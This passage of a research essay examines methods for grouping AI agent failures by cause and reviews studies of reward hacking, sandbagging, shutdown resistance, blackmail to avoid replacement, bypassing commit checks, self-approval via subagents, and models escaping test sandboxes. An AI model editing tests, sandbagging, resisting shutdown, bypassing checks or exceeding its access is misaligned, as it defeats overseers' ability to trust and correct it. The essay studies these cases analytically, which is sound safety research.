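On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project, the map showed that MiniMax-M2.5 read the project's history unusually often. The history still contained the original code, and the model was copying it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 points.

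This is a counterfactual test, which is rare in work on grouping AI failures. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests it used only 16 tasks. If so, a loss of 12.5 points is two tasks, which could be chance for any single model. But MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long once it could no longer copy the code, which fits the explanation.

Hodoscope's other examples show that similar actions can need different repairs. Agents copied fixes from project histories on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, as they did on Commit0, but the cause on SWE-bench was a set of outdated software images. Summaries of the two behaviours would be nearly identical, although the Commit0 repair does nothing for SWE-bench. Different actions can also share a cause. When GPT-5 faced deliberately unsolvable coding tasks, it changed the tests, added special cases or kept hidden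 counts to fool the evaluation. These tricks formed separate clusters even though they all had the same trigger, a task that the model could pass only by cheating.

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. Fixed rules, such as "edits a test file", decided what counted. The figures are averages over ten trials:

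| Order of review | Commit0 | Unsolvable tasks | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Alternative using HDBSCAN clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

On SWE-bench, where history-reading actions made up only 2% of all actions and results varied widely between trials, reviewing by HDBSCAN clusters was slower than reviewing at random. Without summaries, Hodoscope did no better than random on the same data. This is good evidence that summaries help reviewers find misbehaviour, but the measure stops at the first case found, so it can't show whether the rest of a cluster has the same cause.

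*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) comes closer to testing the explanations. It uses a dataset of 517 agent runs. One model reads a group of runs together, flags those that exploit the scoring and describes how they do it. A second model judges whether each description matches the labelled technique. These labels still describe types of behaviour, and agents can use the same technique for different reasons, such as because the task is impossible or because an honest solution takes longer.

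Anthropic's recent audits have used other methods. For Claude Sonnet 5's system card, it had Claude models summarise tens of thousands of training transcripts and then summarise the summaries. One finding was that the model increasingly invented information to make tasks solvable. In a separate audit, an investigator model ran about 2,900 sessions, and a judge model scored each one on several dozen predefined dimensions, such as false claims of completion.

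Predefined dimensions make models easier to compare, but they too group behaviours rather than causes. The system card describes a tendency to "shortcut human approval". Its examples include creating subagents to approve the model's own work, deleting information despite a request for confirmation, and using privileges that were clearly out of scope. An average score can't show whether these behaviours have one origin in training or three.

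Researchers can also use similarity to filter transcripts before reading them more closely. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four shared a cause in the test set-up, where one partner had built all the evaluations and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. For its follow-up research on agentic misalignment, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts by hand and published the convincing ones as case studies alongside similar cases, without claiming that any group had a single cause.

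### What each check can detect

A check provides evidence about causes only if its result would probably have been different had the causes been different. Few of the checks meet this standard:

| System | What it compares | What the evidence measures | Independent cause labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Summaries of conversations | Recovery of known topics | No, topic labels |
| Docent | Models' judgements of transcripts | Whether readers can trace claims to runs | No |
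| OpenAI's example | Structured summaries of runs | Whether clusters look like familiar problems | No |
| *ProbeLLM* | Questions joined to errors | Coherence and description quality, as judged by people | No |
| *FailureScope* | Which models fail | Compactness and prediction for new models | No |
| Hodoscope | Summaries of actions, by group | Reviewing effort | No, but one repair tested a cause |

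Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, builds a test of causes into the grouping method itself. A language model groups reasoning problems with a similar structure and proposes several failure modes for each group. Each mode is a condition that should make errors more likely. The method adds these conditions to problems that the model solved, removes them from problems that it failed, and measures how often the model is right under each combination. It then calculates the Shapley value of each mode:

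$$\phi_m = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(B_{\pi,m} \cup \{m\}) - v(B_{\pi,m})\bigr]$$

Here $m$ is the mode, $n$ is the number of modes in the group, and $\pi$ runs over all the orders in which the modes can be added. $B_{\pi,m}$ is the set of modes that come before $m$ in order $\pi$, and $v$ is the share of correct answers when the modes in a set are present. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of adding $m$ over all orders. Suppose a model gets 90% right with neither of two modes, 60% with only the first, 70% with only the second, and 50% with both. Adding the first mode lowers accuracy by 30 points on its own and by 20 when the second is already present, so its Shapley value is −25 points.

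Failures grouped by this method can have several causes, and grouping only narrows down where to look for them. The main weakness is that removing a failure mode can involve simplifying the problem, which might help the model for unrelated reasons. Simplifying another part of the same problem by a similar amount would show how much of the improvement comes from the proposed cause.

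## Experiments that test groups of AI failures against causes

Researchers can be surest of a failure's cause when they caused the failure themselves. Those who study image models have planted errors and then checked whether clustering recovers them. Experiments on language models and agents have so far relied on less reliable labels of cause.

### Planted errors in image models

An image classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on one kind of image, called a slice. Slice discovery methods look for such slices by clustering. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested these methods on 1,235 cases where the slice was known in advance. To produce the errors, the researchers made one type of input rare in the training data, mislabeled some inputs of one type, or created a misleading correlation, for example between birds and skies, so that a model meant to find birds would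 respond to skies. In some cases they simulated the errors instead of training a model. Their own method, also called Domino, found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

These are real causes, in the sense of an origin in training, but the score doesn't measure whether a method groups errors by them. It counts how many of the ten inputs that best fit a cluster come from the planted slice, so a method can scatter the rest of the slice over other clusters without lowering its score. The cause did affect which embeddings worked. On ordinary photos, embeddings from the classifier's own final layer scored nearly 15 points below general-purpose image embeddings, but the gap was much smaller when a misleading correlation had caused the errors. That makes sense, because a model that relies on skies to find birds has to represent skies.

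A slice can look coherent and still mislead people. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe the group on which the model did badly. The researchers then tested the descriptions on new images, counting a description as correct if the model's accuracy on matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino's slices, 49% for a second method's slices, and 35% for random samples of errors.

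The number of images that fitted a description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Slice discovery methods select images that the model got wrong, so a slice might consist of the few snowy photos that the model failed on, even if the model handles most snowy photos well. This is a reason to discount coherence tests like *ProbeLLM*'s odd-one-out task. Only a quarter of the slices received equivalent descriptions from all three people who looked at them.

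Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the software tests in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. They planted nine causes of failure in the inputs to six networks, most of which monitor drivers or help steer cars. For example, they drew masks or sunglasses on faces, blurred or darkened images, and added objects to a back seat. They changed only images that the network had got right. Undoing the change would therefore undo the failure, which makes their labels about as good as labels from patches.

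They then tried 99 combinations of image features and clustering methods. Counting each cause separately for each network, there were 29 causes to find. The combination they recommend found 28, where "found" means that images with that cause make up at least 90% of some cluster. Average purity was 94%. (They average over clusters, so a tiny pure cluster counts as much as a large mixed one.)

But finding the 28 causes took 174 clusters, about six per cause. Combinations that used k-means produced 18 to 24 clusters, much closer to the number of causes, but found only 15 to 20 of the causes. Rare causes were harder for every method to find. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failures, the recommended method found it 85% of the time, compared with 100% for more common causes. One k-means combination found these rare causes only 34% of the time.

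The choice of features mattered even more than the algorithm. Median purity was 80% with features from networks trained on general photos. When those networks were trained further on each network's own images, which didn't include the planted faults, it fell to 40% with density-based clustering and 27% with k-means. The adapted features captured ordinary differences between the images and lost much of what distinguished, for example, a blurred image from a dark one. In terms of the distance condition, the extra training made the context part larger and the cause part smaller.

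Most of the planted causes were also easy to see. A mask or a blur is visible in every image it affects, whereas an agent's transcript may contain no trace of what caused the failure. I therefore treat these results as evidence of what clustering can achieve under good conditions.

Some researchers already treat cluster counts as fault counts. *CAFD* (2026), a method for testing image models, defines faults as distinct root causes and estimates their number with a similar clustering method. The evidence that each cluster has one cause includes heatmaps, which show how features vary among the images in a cluster. But the algorithm grouped those images because their features were similar. If the method splits causes as finely as Attaoui and colleagues' did, a model with 28 faults would appear to have 174.

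### Weak topics in language models

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether automatic methods can rediscover areas in which a language model is known to be weak. It used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems that each belong to one of 49 curriculum standards, and the maths and health questions in MMLU, which are sorted by subject. A standard or subject counted as a known weakness if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. GPT-4o had one such weakness on MathCAMPS and GPT-3.5 had five.

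They compared four methods. In *Direct*, GPT-4o receives all the wrong answers and describes what they have in common. *D5* describes how the wrong answers differ from the right ones. The other two methods start from embeddings. *IntegrAI* clusters them, uses a language model to describe each cluster, and refines the description using similar examples from outside the cluster. *Mapper graphs* builds a network of overlapping clusters, merges neighbours that contain many errors, and describes the results.

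A separate model, o3-mini, then rated how well each generated description matched each known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Each weakness received the rating of its best-matching description, and a method's score was the average of these ratings over all weaknesses. The model's ratings agreed closely with a human judge's. Stringham and colleagues consider a description rated 4 detailed enough to be useful, while one rated 3 often leaves out something important.

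| Method | MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | MMLU maths, GPT-3.5 | MMLU health, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.67 | 2.86 | 4.47 | 3.50 |
| D5 | 2.40 | 3.29 | 2.93 | 2.83 |
| IntegrAI | 3.13 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.67 |
| Mapper graphs | 3.00 | 3.62 | 4.53 | 1.67 |

No method is reliably good, and Mapper graphs has both the best and the worst score in the table. The high scores on MMLU maths are probably slightly inflated, because every maths subject counted as a weakness and a method could do well just by naming areas of maths. Giving the methods the model's written reasoning as well as the problems helped in some cases and hurt in others. Where it hurt, the descriptions tended to become more general, mentioning only how complex the problems were or how many steps they took.

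The labels here are topics and skills, not causes. A model can get a linear equation wrong because it miscopied a number, made an arithmetic error or moved a term to the wrong side, and it can make the same mistakes in a geometry problem. Recovering the topic should be easier than recovering the cause because the topic is visible in the question, which makes the mediocre scores more discouraging. The scores also measure only whether a method finds the known weaknesses. A method that produced 40 descriptions, five of which matched, would score as well as one that produced only those five.

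Descriptions of topics can still be useful. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people a set of failure descriptions for GPT-3.5, and 18 of them got better at predicting when the model would be wrong, although they saw the same questions before and after. On questions about some subjects, people's predictions got worse, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them.

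### How ProbeAgent groups failures

Huang and colleagues built ProbeAgent to group agent failures by cause. They ran 22 combinations of model and harness on 347 tasks, which GPT-5.6 had constructed from 14 benchmark tasks. A faulty task can itself cause a failure, so they confirmed that a reference solution passes each task and that doing nothing fails it. A second GPT-5.6 session then looked for shortcuts and unstated requirements, and rejected 638 candidate tasks that had passed the first check. A manual audit of 20 tasks still found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Failures on such tasks may be weak evidence about the agent.

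For each failed run, GPT-5.6 reads the transcript and the checker's feedback and writes an explanation of every error it finds, including the suspected trigger and the correction. ProbeAgent embeds this explanation along with a summary, so it never compares the transcripts directly.

ProbeAgent then links pairs of failures using two cutoffs, which it sets from GPT-5.6's judgements of a sample of pairs. Among the sampled pairs, at least 90% of those above the upper cutoff must share a mechanism, and at least 98% of those below the lower cutoff must not. ProbeAgent links every pair above the upper cutoff and none below the lower one. GPT-5.6 decides whether to link a pair in between, but only if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours.

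Failures that are connected by links, directly or through other failures, form a provisional group $K$. ProbeAgent keeps the group if

$$d_{\text{in}}(K) - d_{\text{out}}(K) \geq \mu$$

Here $d_{\text{in}}$ is the *average* similarity between members, $d_{\text{out}}$ is the *highest* similarity between any member and any failure outside the group, and $\mu$ is a margin, set to 0.02 in the main analysis. If a group fails this test, ProbeAgent removes its weakest links until it splits into smaller groups, then tests those. A group with one failure passes automatically. Finally, GPT-5.6 tries to write a description that fits every member of the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it.

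Comparing an average with a maximum makes it easy for a group to fail, because one close outsider is enough, however well the members fit together. Once a group splits, its pieces become outsiders to one another. These pieces are often very similar, so they are more likely to split again.

The grouping is fine-grained. The 1,244 failures form 565 groups, the largest of which has 15 failures. Of the 565 groups, 361 contain a single failure, 177 contain several failures from one combination of model and harness, and only 27 span more than one combination.

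Huang and colleagues also sorted 961 of the failures into eight fixed categories. ProbeAgent had spread the 264 failures in the category for incomplete work over 163 groups. They take this as evidence that ProbeAgent finds distinctions that a broad category hides. It surely finds some, since planning an action without taking it and stopping before delivering a file are different errors. But ProbeAgent could also have split about 40 causes into four groups each, and we can't tell from the counts whether it did.

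One published description looks like a case of this. It covers agents that keep researching until the run ends and never create the required file, "when the deliverable is a JSON file". It would leave out any agents that made the same mistake with CSV files, yet Huang and colleagues' own example of a shared error is an agent that fails to deliver a CSV file in one task and a JSON file in another.

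Over-splitting might also explain why so few groups span different harnesses. Claude Sonnet 5 ran in four harnesses, starting from the same four benchmark tasks, and four of the six pairs of harnesses had no group in common. Either the harness changes how the model fails, or the groups are too narrow to show that the failures are the same. (The agents also didn't all face the same tasks.)

### How a few links merge hundreds of failures

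The group-level test is meant to stop links between pairs of failures from merging far too many failures into one group. When Huang and colleagues removed the test, 23 groups remained, and one of them contained 650 of the 961 failures.

This is called chaining, and it happens because two failures can each resemble a third without resembling each other. Suppose one agent stops before saving its report, a second saves a half-finished report, a third saves a full report with some figures missing, and a fourth saves a full report with wrong figures. A careful judge might link each failure to the next, although the first and last have little in common. Software that groups all connected failures would then put all four together.

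Mistaken links have the same effect. Between two groups of ten failures there are 100 pairs. If the judge wrongly links 1% of such pairs, independently of one another, the chance that at least one link joins the two groups is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

So a judge that is right about 99% of these pairs will still merge the two groups more than half the time, which makes high accuracy on pairs very weak evidence that the groups are good.

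### What the agreement score measures

To score the groups, Huang and colleagues set aside a quarter of the failures before grouping the rest. GPT-5.6 reads the group descriptions and assigns each held-out failure to a group, or to none. It then compares each assigned failure with one member of its group and judges whether the two share a mechanism. Agreement is the fraction of assigned failures that GPT-5.6 judges to share a mechanism with that member.

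| Variant (961 failures, margin 0.05) | Pairs judged | Groups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7,449 | 505 | 91.8% |
| 5 nearest neighbours instead of 15 | 2,614 | 506 | 93.3% |
| 30 nearest neighbours | 14,297 | 505 | 92.4% |
| One similarity cutoff, no pairs judged | 0 | 500 | 92.1% |
| No group-level test | 7,449 | 23 | 78.0% |

The drop to 78.0% in the last row is good evidence that the group-level test prevents over-merging, at least as judged by GPT-5.6. A repeat of the comparison gave 91.4% with the test and 70.7% without. Still, agreement stayed oddly high when two thirds of the failures were in one group. The judge may be lenient, or few held-out failures may have gone to that group because no description fitted it.

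Splitting a cause into too many groups doesn't lower the score on this measure. If a cause has five groups, a held-out failure counts as correct in any of them. If every failure had its own group, GPT-5.6 would only need to find one similar failure among hundreds, which is much easier than grouping them. Failures that it assigns to no group count as neither correct nor incorrect.

The larger problem is that GPT-5.6 supplies both the explanations and the reference judgements. If it misreads a transcript and attributes a fault in the task to the agent, the embedding, the description and the final comparison all build on that mistake, and agreement can still be perfect. *DISEIL* (2026), which clusters the failures of systems that learn tasks from demonstrations, has the same problem. Its clusters have a purity of 84% to 91% against root-cause labels, but a model inside the system produces those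 labels, so the paper describes the result as internal agreement. Even by those labels, clusters contain 1.35 to 1.86 causes on average.

Judging pairs made no visible difference to ProbeAgent's score. A single similarity cutoff did as well as 7,449 judgements, and doubling the number of judgements hardly changed the score. This is less surprising given that the embedding and the judge both use the same written explanations. The result suggests that much of the score comes from those explanations and the group-level test. One could test this by embedding the transcripts, or plain summaries of them, and leaving the rest of the method unchanged, but the published ablations don't include that comparison.

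As a more independent check, two human annotators looked at 30 held-out failures, each paired once with its assigned description and once with a description from a similar group. They could read the full transcript and didn't know which description was which. One accepted 28 of the assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, and each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives. So the descriptions are usually accurate accounts of what went wrong in the transcript. Huang and colleagues treat the alternatives that the annotators didn't reject as a sign that the descriptions lack specificity, but if a failure fits the descriptions of two groups, the groups may be parts of the same problem.

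### Whether the errors recur in new tasks

ProbeAgent also tests some of its explanations by running the same agent on new tasks that keep the suspected trigger, usually three times per task. GPT-5.6 judges whether the same error occurs, and a task counts if the error occurs in at least one run. The error is classed as a recurring behaviour of the agent if it appears in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

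Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage before the budget ran out:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error appeared in none of the new tasks | 48 |
| It appeared in at least two thirds of them | 20 |
| It appeared in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| The agent attempted fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough tests, about half failed completely and only 21% met the criterion. A strong model wrote all of these explanations after reading the whole transcript. Huang and colleagues' test is the best evidence so far that a plausible diagnosis of a single run often doesn't generalise.

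A failed test doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong, because the agent may make the error only occasionally. If the trigger produces the error in 10% of runs, there is a 39% chance that it won't appear in any of nine runs. Passing is also easier than it looks. If three new tasks are run three times each, an error that occurs in only 30% of runs has a 66% chance of appearing at least once in a given task, and a 73% chance of appearing in at least two of the three tasks.

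More importantly, the new tasks always keep the trigger, so they can show that the error recurs when the trigger is present, but not that it would disappear without it. Suppose an agent often stops early on any long task, and GPT-5.6 attributes this to the requirement to produce a JSON file. New long tasks that require JSON files will reproduce the error, and the wrong explanation will pass. A counterfactual test would need matching tasks without the trigger, as Yang's *TRUE* both adds and removes its suspected conditions. Alternatively, Huang and colleagues could apply the correction that each explanation already proposes and see whether the failure stops.

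The tests also concern individual explanations rather than groups, and only 161 of the 565 groups are linked to any test. Seven groups contain failures that were tested separately. Failures with the same cause should usually give the same result, but in four of these seven groups the results fell into different classes. The sample is tiny, and some of the disagreement may come from tests with too few tasks, but no other part of the study included an experiment on an agent that could have contradicted a group. A natural next step would be to test several failures from each large group.

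### Labels for a better test

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides cause labels that people assigned without using clusters. The labels cover 115 failed runs: 29 from retail customer service, 42 from a system that investigates incidents in cloud services, and 44 from a general-purpose team of agents. Annotators read each run step by step and marked every error. They then worked backwards from the final failure to the earliest error from which the agent never recovered, and assigned that error one of nine root-cause categories, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing information or misunderstanding what the user wanted.

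Anyone could cluster these runs and score the clusters against the categories. The score would need a baseline, because some categories occur mostly in one type of task. For example, all nine runs blocked by safety or access restrictions come from the general-purpose agents. Based on the published percentages, sorting the runs by source gives a purity of 32% and an inverse purity of 55%, so a useful clustering method has to do better than that.

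The categories are broad, however. Misreading a tool's output accounts for nearly a third of the runs, and those failures probably need several different fixes. A method that correctly separated them would score lower on inverse purity. The annotators also only read the runs and didn't rerun the agents to check whether correcting the marked error would have led to success. The 44 general-purpose runs come from Who&When, which had its own annotators, and the two sets of annotators marked the same step in only 16 of them. In one run, the Who&When annotators blamed a web-browsing agent that couldn't open some documents. Barke and colleagues point out that the system recovered by switching to another agent and failed only later, when it invented a file path.

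These labels also give some idea of how reliable a language model's diagnoses are. When GPT-5 chose among the nine categories, its choice matched the annotators' in 25% of the retail runs, 54% of the cloud incidents and 36% of the general-purpose runs. Barke and colleagues' method, which first checks each step against rules derived from the tools, policies and earlier steps, raised these figures to 40%, 60% and 37%. ProbeAgent uses a newer model and free-form explanations, so its error rate could be quite different. But mistakes in a model's explanations will carry over into any grouping based on them.

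Labelling took about 43 hours, or 20 to 24 minutes per run, so over-splitting can add many hours of reading. At 22 minutes per transcript, reading one failure from each of 174 clusters would take 64 hours, compared with 10 hours for 28 clusters. Attaoui and colleagues argue that redundant clusters add little work, but their clusters contain images, which a person can take in very quickly.

Planting known causes would avoid most disputes about labels. A brief arXiv search found no study that does this in language models or agents and then scores clusters of the resulting transcripts, though one may exist. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes software that injects faults into five agent systems at the points where an agent calls a tool, a model, a safety check or another agent. For example, a tool may return an error, or a task may go to the wrong agent. The software records each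 fault separately from the rest of the run. The study uses these records to test whether methods can detect and locate faults, but an evaluator could also use them to score clusters.

Such faults lie outside the model. Researchers could plant causes inside it by training one copy to skip its final checks and another to invent missing data, then running both on the same tasks. Clusters based on subject matter would score badly, because both copies would have worked on the same subjects.

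Even then, some labels would be wrong, because agents also fail for reasons that nobody planted. Let $p_0$ be the failure rate without the planted cause and $p_1$ the rate with it. If planting the cause never prevents a failure that would have happened anyway, the share of failures that it accounts for is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

With rates of 10% and 60%, this is 83%, so about one failure in six would carry the wrong label. The evaluator can reduce this error by choosing tasks the agent almost always completes, as Attaoui and colleagues did by starting from images the network had got right.

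## Investigations of similar misbehaviour with different causes

Outside controlled experiments, investigators have to find the cause of an AI failure because nobody planted it. Gerson and Aditya give the example of a company that catches a model adding a security hole to the code that monitors the model. The model may have been confused, read something in its instructions as a request for the change, or tried to weaken the monitoring. The edited code could be the same in all three cases. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises it and goes ahead. Asking a person to approve risky commands might be enough for a confused model, but a model that knowingly goes ahead could look for a way round the check.

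Researchers call this kind of investigation model forensics. The investigations so far haven't used clustering, but they cover failures that look alike and respond to different changes.

### How an investigation works

*Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a two-step method and applies it in six environments where models do something concerning. The investigators first read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it acts) and list the explanations it suggests. They then change a feature of the prompt or the environment, rerun the model many times, and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

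Reruns can show whether a factor matters, for example by removing a threat to replace the model. They can also test a prediction that separates two explanations. If a model skips work because there is a lot of it, it should skip less when there is less to do, whereas the amount should make little difference if it misunderstood the instructions.

The investigators use "motivation" to mean any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, without implying anything about whether the model has experiences. They call a bad action misaligned if the model knew it went against the user's wishes, and a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm.

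Nobody can look up the true motivation, so the paper accepts an explanation when several independent experiments support it. These experiments give weaker evidence than a patch that stops a crash, because deleting a sentence from a prompt may also change the emphasis of what remains, and the same idea may still appear elsewhere in the files. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers read too much into models' behaviour partly because of insufficient causal testing.

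### Alarming actions with ordinary explanations

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, built an environment in which models resisted shutdown while working on a task, which looked like self-preservation. However, the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the task or allowing shutdown took priority. According to Gerson and Aditya, the models stopped resisting once investigators stated that shutdown had priority, even when the prompt said that the developer would wipe and replace the model.

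The result rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear order. Self-preservation may still have played a part when the order was unclear, because a clear order could suppress the behaviour whatever its cause. Varying the threat while keeping the order unclear would test this more directly.

Gerson and Aditya's own case concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They tested the model DeepSeek R1 with arithmetic questions on which it can score nearly 100%. According to a documentation file, a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have to unlearn some of what it knew. R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a line about wanting to determine whether the model could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

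They removed that line, made the documentation longer and added a comment telling models to ignore the passage about consequences. The rate of low scores fell to 6.5%. In another version, they moved the consequences to a changelog at the bottom of the file, and the rate fell to 4.2%, close to the rate at which R1 scores low by accident. Similar changes reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero.

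Gerson and Aditya conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explains the low scores. That seems too strong, because both versions also made the consequences easier to disregard. A model that sandbagged in order to be deployed might also stop if it attended less to the threat. A cleaner test would leave the consequences where they were and add one sentence asking for the best possible score.

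In the best-known experiment of this kind, models blackmailed a person to avoid being replaced. Hopman and colleagues studied a version in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed the person in 86% of runs. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

If the instruction never prevents blackmail that would otherwise happen, it accounts for (86 − 18)/86, or 79%, of the cases. A cluster of blackmail transcripts would therefore contain both cases that depend on the instruction and cases that don't. Deleting the instruction would look like a very good fix, but about a fifth of the blackmail would remain.

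### Two shortcuts by the same model

Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, took shortcuts in two tasks. In the first, it had to add a marker file to a Python library, install a check that blocks any commit (saved change) while the code contains type errors, and then commit the file. Type errors are places where the code may use the wrong kind of data. The library already had many of them, so the check blocked the commit. The model was supposed to fix them all, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

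The investigators tested whether the amount of work caused the workarounds. When they reduced the number of type errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. They also asked the model what someone else should do in the same situation. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have answered that the errors could stay, but it never did. *Model Incrimination* concludes that the model has a real tendency to choose actions that take less effort.

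In the second task, the investigators asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at maths in general, and gave it some maths problems to check its progress. Kimi often hardcoded, tailoring the prompt to those problems instead of to maths in general. It stopped hardcoding when the harness made it write down, after each turn, whether it was at risk of doing so.

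The investigators take this as a sign of poor judgement rather than an attempt to cheat. But the required note may also have suggested that someone was watching, and a model cheating on purpose might stop for that reason. Requiring an equally frequent note about something unrelated would be a useful control.

In both failures, the model satisfied a check without doing the work the check was meant to verify, so a short summary would make them sound alike. The workarounds became rarer when there was less work, while the other failure stopped after a reminder. This suggests different causes, but the evidence is incomplete because nobody reported trying each remedy on the other failure. If the reminder also stopped the workarounds, a developer could reasonably treat the two as one problem.

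*Model Incrimination* reports low confidence about whether the model knew that its workarounds were against the user's wishes. The investigators let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, including a narrow option that would miss the workaround. A model trying to hide its cheating should have chosen the narrow option more often after cheating than after honest work, but the investigators never saw this. The model might have suspected a test, failed to realise that the narrow option would hide anything, or known that it had cheated and been unwilling to cover it up.

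The paper also finds that reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. Grouping failures from several models could therefore put failures with different causes in the same group, even when every model exploits the scoring in the same way.

### Several causes behind one action

In a companion piece, Aditya and Gerson studied a case with no single explanation. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email in which a Myanmar-based company seeks investment. The company's files include a legal review showing that its main client uses its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs with the review and in none where harmless text replaced it.

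Removing the ethically troubling content reduced the rate from 65% to 35%. Removing other suspected reasons one at a time, such as legal concerns or protection of the investors, lowered it by about 10 percentage points or less. Only removing several reasons together lowered the rate to about 3%.

The researchers also changed the recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. This pattern fits concern for people with money at stake better than a purely ethical motive, which should have led the model to warn the reporter and the regulator more often.

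This makes the 30-point drop harder to interpret. The review lists the surveillance as a financial risk, because many investors have rules against funding such work. Deleting the ethical content therefore also removes a reason to protect the investors. Aditya and Gerson acknowledge that it can be difficult to know what editing a prompt really changes.

Tests that changed one factor at a time missed some causes. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but it lowered the rate of misbehaviour once several stronger motives had been removed.

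Assigning each failure to exactly one group can't represent these failures well, because one warning may depend on both ethics and the investors' money. Grouping by the model's stated reasons wouldn't solve this. Kimi K2.5 usually gave several reasons at once, and the ethical content had the largest effect even though ethics wasn't the reason it cited most often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied mixed causes on a much larger scale. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, ran 23 models more than 600,000 times in 11 environments. In one, an AI assistant that selects messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors randomly and independently. Six were strategic, such as whether the humans' goals conflicted with the model's, whether the model faced replacement,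 and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included instructions to consult people, irrelevant filler text and the date.

They estimated the effect of each factor with the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $p$ is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour, $b$ sets the baseline for a given model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the shift from the setting of factor $i$. The result is an odds ratio, where a ratio of 2 roughly corresponds to a rise in probability from 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%.

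In AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal amounts of the change in behaviour, though AISI cautions that a different choice of factors could have given a different split. Giving the model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with the humans', each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5. AISI takes these strategic effects as some evidence of real misalignment, in contrast to the ordinary explanations above. But it also notes that a conflict might increase the rate simply by drawing the model's attention to the opportunity to misbehave.

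An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 10% to about 14%. So even when the goal conflict is present, around seven in ten of the failures would have happened without it (again assuming it never prevents one). The experiment shows that goal conflict is a cause of suppressed messages, but not in which transcripts it made the difference. The equation also assumes that each factor shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the other settings are, so it would miss an effect like that of the move to Sweden.

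### Why the choice of cases matters

Most of these investigations start with behaviour that someone found by searching for it. Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour in their first environments, so they modified the environments until some appeared. They warn that this search can create false causes.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not it faces a threat. A researcher who writes 20 versions of a threatening scenario and runs each one 20 times has a 79% chance of finding at least one version with three or more cases of misbehaviour. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the measured rate will probably fall from at least 15% to around 5%. The threat will wrongly appear to have caused the difference. Rerunning the original version at the same time would expose the mistake, because its rate would probably fall too.

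Järviniemi and colleagues reduced selection effects by adjusting their environments on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. R1's fall from 60% to 4% is far too large to be an accident of selection, but selection still limits what the cases can show. Lynch and colleagues note that their scenarios often contain details tailored to the models they were working with, so rates can't be compared fairly across models. A collection of interesting cases also can't show what share of alarming transcripts have ordinary explanations.

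### Attacks on real systems

Anthropic investigated three attacks in more depth after the internet incidents described earlier. In each, a model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine as a cybersecurity exercise. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but the models got online and attacked real organisations. Anthropic reran the models from points in the original transcripts, with changes to the evidence in front of them:

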